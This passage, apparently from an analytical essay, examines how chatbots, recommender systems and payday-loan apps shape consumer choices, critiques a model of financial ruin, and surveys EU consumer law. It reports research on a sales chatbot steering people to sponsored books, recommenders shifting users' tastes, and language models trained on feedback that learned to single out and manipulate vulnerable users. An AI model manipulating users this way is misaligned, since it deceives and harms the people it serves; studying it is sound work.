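Since *d* cannot be less than zero, *m* is at least 38.8. The chatbot therefore led at least 38.8 people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book when they otherwise would not have, which is 63 per cent of those who chose one. If it also deterred 5 people in 100, the number it led to choose one rises to 43.8, or 72 per cent of those who did. The formula used earlier for dark patterns also gives 63 per cent, but that figure is exact only if the design deterred nobody, and is otherwise a minimum.

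A neutral chatbot is a better baseline than a search page for measuring the effect of sales talk. The search page listed ten books at a time, two of them sponsored, while the selling chatbot offered five, one of them sponsored. Comparing the two mixes the effect of the sales talk with the effects of chatting and of seeing fewer books. The neutral chatbot used the same format as the selling chatbot without the sales talk, and 26.8 per cent of its users chose a sponsored book. Against that baseline, the sales talk led at least 34.4 people in 100 to choose a sponsored book when they otherwise wouldn't have, or 56 per cent of the selling chatbot's users who chose one. With about 400 people in each group, the 34.4 could be off by about six points either way. The search page is still the right baseline for measuring the effect of replacing a shop's search box with a selling chatbot.

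These figures show causation, but they don't show that the choices were inauthentic. Suppose a well-read bookseller asks customers what they enjoy and recommends a novel. If 61 in 100 buy it and only 22 would have picked it themselves, the same arithmetic applies, but most people would call this good advice. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a 2022 field experiment on the film site MovieLens, shows how advice can have such an effect. Recommendations changed what users believed about films and led them to look up more information. Users were also more likely to watch films they expected to be good and felt more certain about.

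### Why a platform cannot read wants from clicks

Platforms have far more data on behaviour than any experiment, but these data do not settle whether a choice reflects what the buyer wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

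Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a far-sighted self. After each item, the far-sighted self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, it wants to leave, but the impulsive self takes another item with probability *p* each time. An item is worth *v* on average while the interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and viewing it always costs *W* in time. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

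items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The table applies these formulas to four invented feeds, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| More interesting | 80% | 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to put down | 75% | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| Hardest to put down | 75% | 67% | 6 | 0 |

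The second and third feeds both raise viewing from four items to five, but one makes the user better off and the other makes her worse off. A platform that sees only the length of the visit cannot tell them apart. The last feed gets the most viewing but is worth nothing to her. If *p* rises any further, she expects to lose by visiting and stops using the platform, so engagement can rise steadily until she suddenly leaves.

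Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so their model does not depend on greed. They suggest that platforms use additional data and behavioural models to find out which kind of content they have. But according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has largely abandoned recommender systems based on users' own ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well, which is a sensible reason if the goal is to predict clicks.

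Users also click strategically. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports strong evidence that people change their behaviour because they know it will affect later recommendations. A shopper who wants a fishing rod as a present might avoid opening a page about fishing rods because she does not want to see them for a month.

### Regret, returns and cancellations

The simplest alternative is to ask people later whether they regret their choices. The closest large study is about phone use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on an experiment with about 2,000 US adults, reports that more than half thought they used their smartphones too much, and about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Yet most said their phone use made their lives better, and only 19 per cent said it made them worse. People can regret how much they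 do something without regretting doing it at all, so a shopper who thinks she spends too much on gadgets may still be glad to own each of them.

Regret also depends on luck and on what people find out. An investor may regret a sensible purchase because the market fell, and someone who gambled with the rent money may feel no regret because the bet won. A borrower who never learns that another lender charged half as much has no reason to feel regret, even if an app steered her to the expensive loan.

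Returning a product takes some effort, so a return is better evidence of what the buyer wants than a survey answer is. But buyers also return shoes that don't fit, and some order three sizes intending to return two. A return rate may be low only because the shop charges for return postage. Cancellation rates are even less reliable, because the company that makes cancelling hardest may have the lowest rate.

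A shop could use returns to help test whether a low-stock label leads people to buy things they do not want. It would show the label to a random half of its customers and give everyone the same return terms. If the label raised both sales and the share of goods returned, some of the extra buyers probably did not want what they bought. Loans have no close equivalent to returns, because a borrower who has spent the money cannot simply send it back.

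### Changing one's mind after disclosure

Telling buyers how a seller influenced them, then letting them choose again, comes closest to Christman's test of whether they would reject the process. In the bookshop experiment, about one in seven of those who had kept their book after the chatbot's sales talk gave it up once they knew which books were sponsored.

It is hard to know what the readers who gave up their books were rejecting. Readers who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout gave up their books at about the same rate as readers who had seen none. Salvi and colleagues think readers learned much less from the labels than from the later explanation. Some readers may also have been reacting to the explanation rather than the book. Someone can give up a novel she would have enjoyed because she resents how a shop sold it to her.

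The size of the alternative payment matters too. Salvi and colleagues offered one dollar because almost everyone in a pilot took the cash when offered two. At two dollars, hardly anyone would have had a book to give up, so the test could not have measured the effect of disclosure.

Participants also reported how well the book suited them and how likely they were to read it in the next month. Those who had used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who had used search, but they were no more confident in their book and no more likely to expect to read it. These questions are useful because someone can dislike the shopping experience and still look forward to the book. Asking participants later whether they had read it would be even more useful.

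### Choosing again after a delay

If an influence works through a passing mood, its effect should fade. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested this with short conversations in which commercial chatbots acted as neutral thinking partners. Immediately afterwards, people gave personal goals, such as their own success, 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight on the researchers' scale than a control group did. By the next task, the difference had nearly disappeared. A shop that measured satisfaction at checkout would be measuring it when such a shift was largest.

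Other effects last longer, but a lasting effect is not necessarily bad. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or another person. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who talked to a person. In a separate study, 981 people chatted with ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and their preferences moved towards AI when the conversations became personal. The participants in the shorter experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so they may simply have learned something about it.

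People can also want something more while enjoying it less, so coming back for more is weak evidence that they approve of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots that tried to befriend users with colder ones in a four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Users at first rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the four weeks, users also became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, like those companies use to train chatbots, overstate people's long-term approval.

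A delayed test also needs a baseline, because people change their minds even without a seller's influence. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how they wanted AI to behave, and 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their views. That suggests considerable stability, although seeing their old answers may have encouraged people to agree with them. A shop could avoid this by asking customers to choose again from the same products without reminding them what they had bought.

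### Paying for limits on oneself

Someone who pays to restrict her own future choices reveals what she thinks of the desires she expects to have. Such payments are therefore the nearest thing to a behavioural measure of Frankfurt's second-order volitions. In the best-known study, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), most participants set binding limits on their phone screen time, and participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits.

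The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of six tempting apps, and asked everyone how much the offer was worth to them. Suppose someone expects to earn $30 this way. If she is happy with how much she uses her phone, the offer is worth less than $30 to her, because she has to give up time she enjoys. If she would rather have the offer than a guaranteed $35, she probably wants the incentive itself. When choosing between the offer and a fixed payment, 24 per cent of participants said they valued the offer more because they wanted a reason to cut down.

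The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. Three to six weeks after they ended, use was still 12 minutes a day lower, which suggests that habit was part of the problem. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the time people spent on the apps.

People may buy limits to please the researchers or because they misunderstand the offer, a concern Carrera and co-authors raised in work on exercise. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them more also reported more trouble controlling their phone use. This is a good defence of their study, but it doesn't address people who are unaware that they have a problem and so have no reason to pay for a limit. Participants in the control group underestimated their future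 phone use by about 4 per cent, so there may be few such people among phone users.

A similar experiment on borrowing involved 1,205 customers at 41 payday lending centres in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, report that these borrowers would pay a significant premium for an incentive to avoid borrowing again. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to take another loan, but the rest predicted correctly on average. Experts the researchers surveyed had expected borrowers to be far more optimistic about avoiding another loan.

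Most of these borrowers therefore foresaw their future borrowing and wanted to borrow less. But wanting to borrow less in future does not make today's loan inauthentic, because that loan may pay for a car repair the borrower needs to get to work. The measure covers a pattern of behaviour and cannot identify which purchases or loans the person would disown.

### Which judgement should count

These measures can conflict. A shopper might want headphones late at night, regret buying them the next morning and be delighted with them a year later. Economists face the same difficulty when judging what makes people better off, because they usually treat choices as evidence of preferences.

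In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a solution that distinguishes the options from the conditions in which someone chooses, such as the order of a list. They count one option as clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. An analyst may first set aside choices made in misleading conditions if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options.

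Suppose a shopper always picks the 160-euro headphones, except when the 240-euro pair is falsely labelled as about to sell out. Excluding the choices she made under the false label leaves a clear ranking. If she instead picks whichever pair is listed first, she makes no factual mistake in either order, so there are no choices to exclude and the method gives no ranking. The payday message is a harder case because someone has to decide whether a full bank account misleads her, which cannot be determined from her choices alone.

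Sunstein's standard for a nudge is that it should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The standard works well when someone already has a clear aim, such as paying the rent before anything else. Sunstein accepts that it may not settle cases where people would be content with either outcome, or where the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. A shopper who would be happy with either pair of headphones will approve of whichever pair the shop put first. The standard also does not specify whether to ask her before the purchase, the next morning or a year later.

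Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raise a more basic objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that much of this work treats a person as a rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, whose preferences economists could recover by removing the errors. Psychology gives no reason to believe that such a chooser exists. Someone who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there may not be making an error. Even with perfect information and unlimited attention, she could have no preference that is independent of the display.

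Kleinberg and colleagues are open to this objection because they stipulate that the far-sighted self's preferences are the "actual" ones. That self may be too strict, as when someone on a diet refuses cake at her best friend's wedding.

Even if people have no inner rational chooser, researchers can show that a false label about stock levels led a shopper to buy. Bernheim and Rangel's method does not strictly require such a chooser either, because it can leave two options unranked.

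### When the software changes the buyer's tastes

Asking the buyer becomes less informative if a recommender system has changed her tastes, because she will judge the system's suggestions by the tastes it gave her. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure such changes before a company puts a new system into use. Their method has three steps:

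1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how their tastes change.
2. Use the model to simulate how those tastes would develop under the new system.
3. Compare the result with changes that seem safe, such as those that would occur if users saw randomly chosen items.

The comparison measures how much users would have valued the items they pick under the new system if their tastes had been different. The researchers tested this on simulated users with two systems. One maximised only long-term engagement, while the other also had to score well by users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed if shown random items.

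| System | Value by users' new tastes | Value by their original tastes | Value by tastes developed with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement and the two safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first system looks better when judged only by users' current satisfaction. But the items it recommended would have been worth nothing to those users under their original preferences. The safeguards reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and kept the recommendations close to what users originally liked.

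Because the researchers designed the simulation to reward changing people's tastes, it does not show how often real systems do this. The method also infers tastes from choices, so it has the same problem as the example of the guest and the crisps. Showing people random items is a strange baseline for life without influence. Against that baseline, a system that helped someone discover a lasting love of jazz might look suspicious. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will sometimes flag harmless changes.

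Later work has tried to use real data to separate users' own choices from the software's influence. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared real users' viewing with that of bots that followed only the recommendations. The users watched more partisan videos than the bots did, so the recommendations had a moderating effect. The same design could compare a shopper with a bot that always opens the top product. It would measure the system's influence from the start of the comparison, but the shopper's tastes might already reflect years of earlier recommendations.

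Researchers also disagree about what a system should aim for. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives a theoretical method for recommending things people like while leaving their tastes roughly unchanged. However, keeping someone's tastes fixed can harm her if they were already bad for her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. A system that serves each preference as it arises is rewarded for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy, while one that serves only her initial preferences can lock her into them. Each of the eight either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

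*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. In education, for instance, the benchmark might be a human tutor's influence. For a shop, a knowledgeable sales assistant might be a fairer benchmark than a random list of products.

Average regret, like the average effects in the notification tests, can hide harm to a few customers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others well.

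## Choices made under financial constraint

The measures in the previous section cover whether a buyer would stand by her choice, but not what else she could have chosen. Someone who is short of money can fully stand by a choice she makes only because her other options are worse.

### A costly loan that the borrower endorses

Suppose Elena, a warehouse worker in Indiana, needs 250 dollars to repair the car she drives to work. She has no savings, her bank has refused her credit, and she will lose her job if she misses another shift. She takes out a payday loan, which is due on her next payday, in two weeks. Indiana lets lenders charge 15 per cent on a loan of this size, according to Allcott and colleagues' study of payday borrowers, so she will owe 287.50 dollars. If she has to borrow the 250 dollars again every two weeks, she will have paid 150 dollars in fees after eight weeks and will still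 owe the 250.

Elena read the terms, compared the fee with losing her job, and decided to borrow. No app prompted her. Although she wishes she had a better option, her choice is authentic on the endorsement view because she wants to act on her desire for the loan. It is also authentic on the history view because she would not disown that desire if she reviewed how it arose.

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) distinguishes the authenticity of a person's desires, which is a matter of autonomy, from her freedom to act on them. On some views, she is free only if she also has enough resources to carry them out. Elena's choice is authentic, but by this standard she has little freedom.

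Conversely, a person can have plenty of acceptable options and still make a choice that is much less clearly their own. Paul has 5,000 dollars in savings but takes out the same loan at midnight, after an app falsely tells him that the offer is about to expire. He had decided not to borrow, and still thinks that decision was right.

The philosopher Joseph Raz treats both problems as threats to autonomy. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises the requirements for autonomy in his book *The Morality of Freedom* as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which for Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation. Paul's independence is in doubt, while Elena lacks options. In Raz's best-known example of missing options, a man has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he cannot live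 on his own terms.

Raz is concerned with how a whole life goes, so one loan taken in desperation does not make Elena's life unautonomous, though years of such choices might. Having more options is not always better. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that an "enticing" option can lead people down paths they did not want to take. The same loan offer could help Elena keep her job but make it harder for Paul to keep his resolution.

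### When a lack of options forces a choice

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is forced if a person makes it because she has no alternative that is acceptable by an objective standard. Hirose quotes this view in a review of Olsaretti's book, *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*. By this definition, Elena's choice to take the loan was forced, even if the lender did not threaten her or break any rule.

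Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the borrower believes about her options. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, imagines a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber because she wrongly thinks his gun is loaded. She had an acceptable alternative but did not know it, so she still acted non-voluntarily. Similarly, suppose a credit union would have lent Elena the money cheaply, but a loan-comparison app showed her only payday lenders because they pay commission. The app would have made her choice non-voluntary without changing what she wanted.

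De Jasay objects in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that in Olsaretti's scheme forcing happens "without anyone having to do any forcing". That is a good reason not to blame the lender for Elena's situation, but it does not give her another option. Her endorsement also does not show that the terms are fair. David Enoch points out that people usually consent and form preferences within a heavily restricted set of options, and that the moral force of their consent depends on those conditions.

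### A model of spending and ruin

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana try to show mathematically that limits on "consumer agency" lead to financial ruin. They use the term for independence from manipulation as well as freedom from constraint, so their argument covers both Paul and Elena. Their consumer chooses how much to spend in each period so as to maximise the expected value of

*u*(*c*₀) + *βu*(*c*₁) + *β*²*u*(*c*₂) + …

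Here *c* is spending, *u* is the benefit, or "utility", she gets from it, and *β* is the discount factor, which gives later periods less weight. Each extra dollar spent adds less utility than the one before. Her assets follow the equation given earlier, and she cannot spend more than she has. Ruin means her assets fall to zero or below at some point.

These rules conflict with the definition of ruin. If she never spends more than she has and earns something every month, she always starts the next month with some money. According to one of the paper's proofs, ruin requires a period without income. The theorems make more sense if ruin means being unable to make a required payment.

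### Obligatory payments

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana first consider obligatory spending, such as insurance, child support, loan repayments and unavoidable platform fees. Their first theorem is that a rational consumer who must spend the same amount every period will go to ruin.

The proof compares living on one's income forever with spending everything at once. If average income is *Y*, living on it gives a total utility of at most *u*(*Y*)/(1 − *β*), which is 20√*Y* with square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.95. Spending starting assets of *a*₀ at once gives √*a*₀, which is larger only if *a*₀ is more than 400 times *Y*. Someone who earns $2,000 a month would need over $800,000 in savings. The proof therefore applies to people who have saved more than 33 years' income and would rather spend it all at once than live on their income.

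A different argument extends the result to smaller savings but does not make it more worrying. Suppose the same person has a steady income and savings of 1,200 dollars. Her best fixed amount is about 2,007 dollars a month, which uses up her savings after nearly 14 years. Her impatience causes this ruin, because at a monthly discount factor of 0.95 she values a dollar that far away at about a fiftieth of a cent. The model also lets her choose the fixed amount at the start, so the amount represents a plan she cannot revise, not a bill that somebody else imposes.

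Obligatory payments matter because they leave less money to cover a fall in income. Of two workers who each earn 2,000 dollars a month, one might have committed 1,400 dollars to rent and other bills, and the other 1,900. If their pay drops by 10 per cent, the first still has 400 dollars left after bills, but the second is 100 dollars short.

### Persuasion

The second theorem is supposed to cover algorithmic persuasion. The consumer must spend at least a necessary amount each month, which averages *B*, and anything above that counts as impulsive. The theorem assumes that average income *Y* is below *B*. It also assumes that income stays within *ε* of its average and necessary spending within *δ*. Once enough time *T* has passed, the chance that she still has money is at most

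exp[−(*B* − *Y*)²*T* / 8(*δ* + *ε*)²]

Suppose a consumer's monthly income averages 2,000 dollars and varies by up to 200, her necessary spending averages 2,100 and varies by up to 100, and she starts with 1,200 dollars. She is 100 dollars short in an average month, so her expected savings run out in month 12. The theorem's upper limit on her chance of staying solvent falls to 3.6 per cent only in month 240, after 20 years. An earlier line of the proof gives a tighter limit, which reaches the same figure by month 83. If income and spending are equally likely to take any value in their ranges and vary independently from month to month, her actual chance is about 3 per cent in month 24. The theorem's limit is valid under that independence, but it is too loose to show that ruin comes early.

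The bigger problem is that the proof does not involve persuasion. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana replace the consumer's total spending with her necessary spending, which is never higher, and show that even this exhausts her savings. The result follows entirely from the gap between income and necessities, so it would hold even if nothing persuaded her to spend more. If persuasion led her to spend another 50 dollars a month, her savings would run out in month 8 instead of month 12, but the theorem does not cover that difference.

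### The simulations

In an appendix, Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana present simulations as illustrations of the theory. Each follows 50,000 imaginary consumers for up to 100 months. In the main simulation, consumers start with $141,140. Their income averages $5,957 a month and their spending is set to average $5,253, so income exceeds spending, unlike in the second theorem. A significant share are still ruined within ten months.

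A consumer would have to overspend by about 14,000 dollars a month to use up that much money in ten months. The likely reason is the discount factor of 0.95, which is reasonable for a year, but the simulation applies it every month. Spending a year away therefore gets only 54 per cent of the weight of spending today. The appendix describes no comparison group without persuasion, so the simulation cannot show how much persuasion contributes to the overspending.

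The comparison of income groups has the same problem. Low-income consumers earn an average of 1,899 dollars and spend 2,850, and nearly all are ruined in the first month. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana conclude that these consumers cannot sustain even a minimal standard of living. But if they start with the same assets as the main group, as the description suggests, their savings would cover the shortfall for more than 12 years. They also have a monthly discount factor of 0.5, at which 100 dollars of spending a year away counts for about 2 cents, while high-income consumers have a factor of 0.9. The finding that poorer people run out of money sooner therefore comes from a simulation in which they are assumed to be far more impatient.

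### What a model of persuasion would need

A useful model would start with someone who can afford her necessities. Suppose she earns 2,100 dollars a month, spends 2,000 on necessities, saves the remaining 100 and already has savings of 1,200. If an app's messages lead her to spend another 150 a month, she must draw 50 a month from her savings, which run out in two years. In this case, persuasion does cause her financial ruin. If her necessities cost only 1,700 dollars, she would still save 250 a month despite the same messages. The harm from persuasion therefore depends partly on how much money a person has left after paying for necessities.

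The model would also need a rule, preferably based on experiments, that links what the software does to what the consumer spends, and a standard for deciding whether the extra spending is what she wants. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana's consumer always maximises her own utility, so everything she buys is by definition her best choice, and persuasion cannot lead her to a worse one. Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between an impulsive self and a far-sighted self would provide a standard, though a disputed one.

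Finally, the model would have to allow borrowing. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana acknowledge that theirs doesn't, so it cannot represent the instalment credit they name as a cause of overspending. Borrowing could change the results in either direction. A 200-dollar payday loan with a 30-dollar fee can get someone through a single bad month, but if they are short every month, the fee makes the next month's shortfall bigger.

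### Unstable work schedules

In the third case, which does not depend on persuasion, some employers use scheduling software that changes workers' hours at short notice. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana argue that workers can't plan their spending if they don't know what they will earn. Their theorem comes from *Counting Hours, Counting Losses* (2025), an earlier paper they wrote with two colleagues. The theorem compares someone who knows her income *k* periods ahead with someone who knows only the likely range.

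In a simplified example, a worker earns 1,600 dollars in each of the first two months. In the next two, she will earn either 1,600 or 400 a month, depending on her shifts. Her necessities cost 900 a month. If she knows at the start that she will earn only 400 in each of the later months, she can spend 1,000 in each of the four months and cover her necessities throughout. If she does not know, she might compromise and spend 1,300 a month at first. If she then earns only 400 a month, she has 700 to spend in each of the last two months, 200 less than her necessities cost, even though her total income is the same.

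The theorem proves that for some patterns of income, the advantage of knowing ahead grows at least in proportion to *k*. It does not prove that every worker gains this much. In the proof, the period also gets longer as *k* increases, so the guaranteed advantage per month stays the same. The theorem therefore does not show that four weeks' notice is worth twice as much to a particular worker as two. The basic point is still sound, and it is the most useful result in the paper.

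### How much pay varies

Unstable pay is common. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) uses US payroll records from 2010 to 2023, which covered two to four million workers at any given time, according to Chicago Booth. According to a summary by the bank JPMorganChase, in 15 per cent of months workers' pay was at least 10 per cent below its median for the previous three months. The worker who had committed 1,900 of her 2,000 dollars would fall short in at least those months if her pay followed this pattern and she had no savings. She would probably fall short in more, because a drop of just over 5 per cent would be enough.

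Ganong and colleagues find that low-paid hourly workers have the least stable pay, largely because their employers change their hours. They also find that unstable pay makes people's spending less stable and leads more of them to leave their jobs. This is good evidence that unpredictable income disrupts financial decisions, but it does not show that scheduling software causes the unpredictability, because employers can also change hours without software.

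Equally volatile earnings can reflect very different circumstances. Jenkins and co-authors find that month-to-month volatility in Britain is highest among the top and bottom tenths of earners. The top earners get bonuses, while the lowest earners probably have unstable hours, including on zero-hours contracts. A partner's income offsets only some of the volatility. In Norway, Andresen, Kostøl and colleagues find in *Monthly Earnings Volatility and Household Pooling* that earnings are 12 to 35 per cent less volatile for households than for individuals.

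### Teaching people to budget

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana's main remedy is "value deliberation", in which people weigh their competing needs before they spend. A consumer would pay for essentials first, budget what is left, and treat recommendations as ideas to explore. The paper's fourth theorem, which is meant to support this remedy, states that a consumer who spends optimally will avoid ruin if her income always covers her fixed expenses and she is not too impatient.

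This leaves out the people in the second theorem, whose income does not cover their necessities on average. It also does not show that budgeting helps the people it does include. The model forbids overspending, so anyone with an income every month avoids ruin however carelessly she spends. The consumer in the model also plans perfectly from the start, so she has nothing to learn from a course.

Better evidence comes from payday lending. Allcott and colleagues describe a study by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse in which first-time borrowers borrowed less after learning about the fees and how often people borrow again. A later study found that similar information also had material effects when lenders throughout Texas had to provide it. Such information probably helps inexperienced borrowers most, because in the Indiana experiment the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated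 their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points.

The average borrower put that chance at 70 per cent, close to the actual 74 per cent, so most borrowers had little to learn about it. More than half said they would "very much" like extra motivation to stay out of payday debt. Such borrowers may need help acting on a judgement they have already made. Paul is in a similar position. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana suggest a delay before someone can start using buy now, pay later, which might help him keep his resolution. Elena has already compared her options carefully, and a budgeting course would not pay for her car repair.

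### Changing the options

Banning payday loans would protect Paul but would take away the only option that lets Elena keep her job. In Allcott and colleagues' economic model, a ban leaves borrowers worse off than existing regulation does. Limits on repeat borrowing help in some versions of the model by getting people to repay sooner. The researchers measure borrowers' welfare by their long-run preferences, a disputed standard, but say that other standards would probably make most regulation look worse.

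Schedule laws address one cause of the shortage. US cities and states have passed "fair workweek" laws to make hours more stable, and Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana also cite a 2014 bill in Congress that would have required two weeks' notice of changes. They write that notice has improved workers' finances, but the research they cite relies on theorems and simulations. Notice could help the worker in the four-month example, because her income covers her needs over the whole period, but it would not help someone whose pay falls $100 short every month. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana also note that such rules may not cover gig workers.

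People with a permanent shortfall need higher income or lower costs. Olsaretti's account of forced choice supports giving everyone a range of acceptable options, for example through a guaranteed minimum. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) argues that a basic income is the most effective way to let people refuse a bad deal. Both arguments concern what voluntary exchange requires and leave open how large the payment should be and who should pay for it.

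Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana argue more broadly that society has to cultivate consumer agency rather than take it for granted. Their theorems don't prove this, since a result about when savings run out cannot establish what people ought to value. Raz's view that autonomy depends on conditions a person cannot secure alone supports the claim better. But "cultivating agency" can mean protecting people's judgement or giving them better options, and success at one does not guarantee the other. Elena, for example, could learn to recognise every sales tactic and still have to take the loan.

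## European law on distorted consumer choice

Paul took out his payday loan after an app falsely told him that the offer was about to expire. That message would be illegal in the European Union, where the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false claims that an offer will last only a very short time when they are used to rush people into deciding. The directive would not help Elena, who understood her loan and took it because she had no better option.

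EU law protects transactional decisions rather than authentic choice as such. A transactional decision is a consumer's decision whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or use a product. The law mainly aims to ensure that this decision is informed.

### When a trader distorts a decision

The false deadline is on the directive's blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A more general test applies to practices outside the list. It covers conduct that falls short of professional standards and is likely to "materially distort" consumers' behaviour, which the directive defines in two parts:

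- The practice appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes the consumer to take a transactional decision that she would not have taken otherwise.

The first part, which requires that the practice impair consumers' ability to decide, keeps the rule from covering good advice. A well-read bookseller may change what most customers buy without impairing that ability. The second part is a claim about what would have happened without the practice, which a randomised trial measures.

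Neither part of the test depends on whether buyers approve of what they bought. A shop that falsely claims to have only two pairs of headphones left breaks the law even if every customer is happy with their purchase. A shopper who buys the headphones after resolving to pay her rent first has no complaint under this test if the shop told her the truth and left her able to weigh it.

Another EU rule comes closest to letting her judgement the next morning override her choice the evening before. She can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 online sellers have had to provide a button for doing so. If she bought the headphones with linked credit, returning them also ends the credit agreement.

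### The average consumer and the Compass Banca ruling

Authorities normally judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts can apply this standard without a survey because it is a legal test, not a statistical average. A shop whose confusing button misleads 15 in 100 customers may still escape liability if a reasonably careful person would have noticed the trick. The standard is stricter for traders whose practices foreseeably affect a particularly vulnerable group.

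Many of the experiments on shopping software don't fit this picture well. People who had all the facts still chose inferior chargers because an algorithm had supposedly recommended them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered how far the average consumer can have such weaknesses in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), which it decided on 14 November 2024.

Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers personal loans together with insurance unrelated to the loan. Although customers could refuse the insurance, Italy's competition authority considered the practice aggressive because people who saw both products together might think they needed one to get the other. It wanted the bank to leave some time between signing the two contracts. An Italian court then asked whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect research on "bounded rationality", meaning the limits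 of people's ability to process information and judge well.

The Court of Justice kept the standard of the reasonably careful person but held that even such a person can have cognitive biases. It also held that selling the two products together is not always unfair. An authority must show that the particular presentation was likely to affect such a person's consent enough to distort her behaviour. It may then require a pause between the signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would solve the problem.

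Authorities can therefore use behavioural research as evidence, but cannot condemn a design just because it resembles one that misled people in a laboratory. As a remedy, the pause would do little for someone who wants the insurance, but it would give someone like Paul time to remember a decision he had already made.

### Bans on manipulation by platforms and AI systems

The Digital Services Act is one of two newer laws that explicitly refer to manipulation. Its Article 25, which has applied since February 2024, bans online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interfaces, or otherwise distorting or impairing users' ability to make "free and informed decisions". A marketplace that hosts other sellers counts as a platform, but a shop that sells only its own stock does not. Small platforms are exempt. Article 25 also does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial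 Practices Directive or EU data protection law covers. A false stock warning on a marketplace, for example, falls under the older directive, so Article 25 adds much less to consumer protection than its wording suggests.

The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI systems, which has applied since February 2025, defines distortion almost exactly as the 2005 directive does. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. But the distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. One unwanted pair of headphones is unlikely to cause that much harm, but a series of expensive loans might.

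The AI Act separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. The Commission's guidelines on the Act give the example of software that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in serious financial trouble. This is the only rule so far that might help Elena. It would restrict who can be targeted with such loans, though it would not get her a cheaper one.

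### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation. Each member state has to achieve a directive's aims through its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly, so one text would replace 27 national versions. The regulation would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices, including the blacklist.

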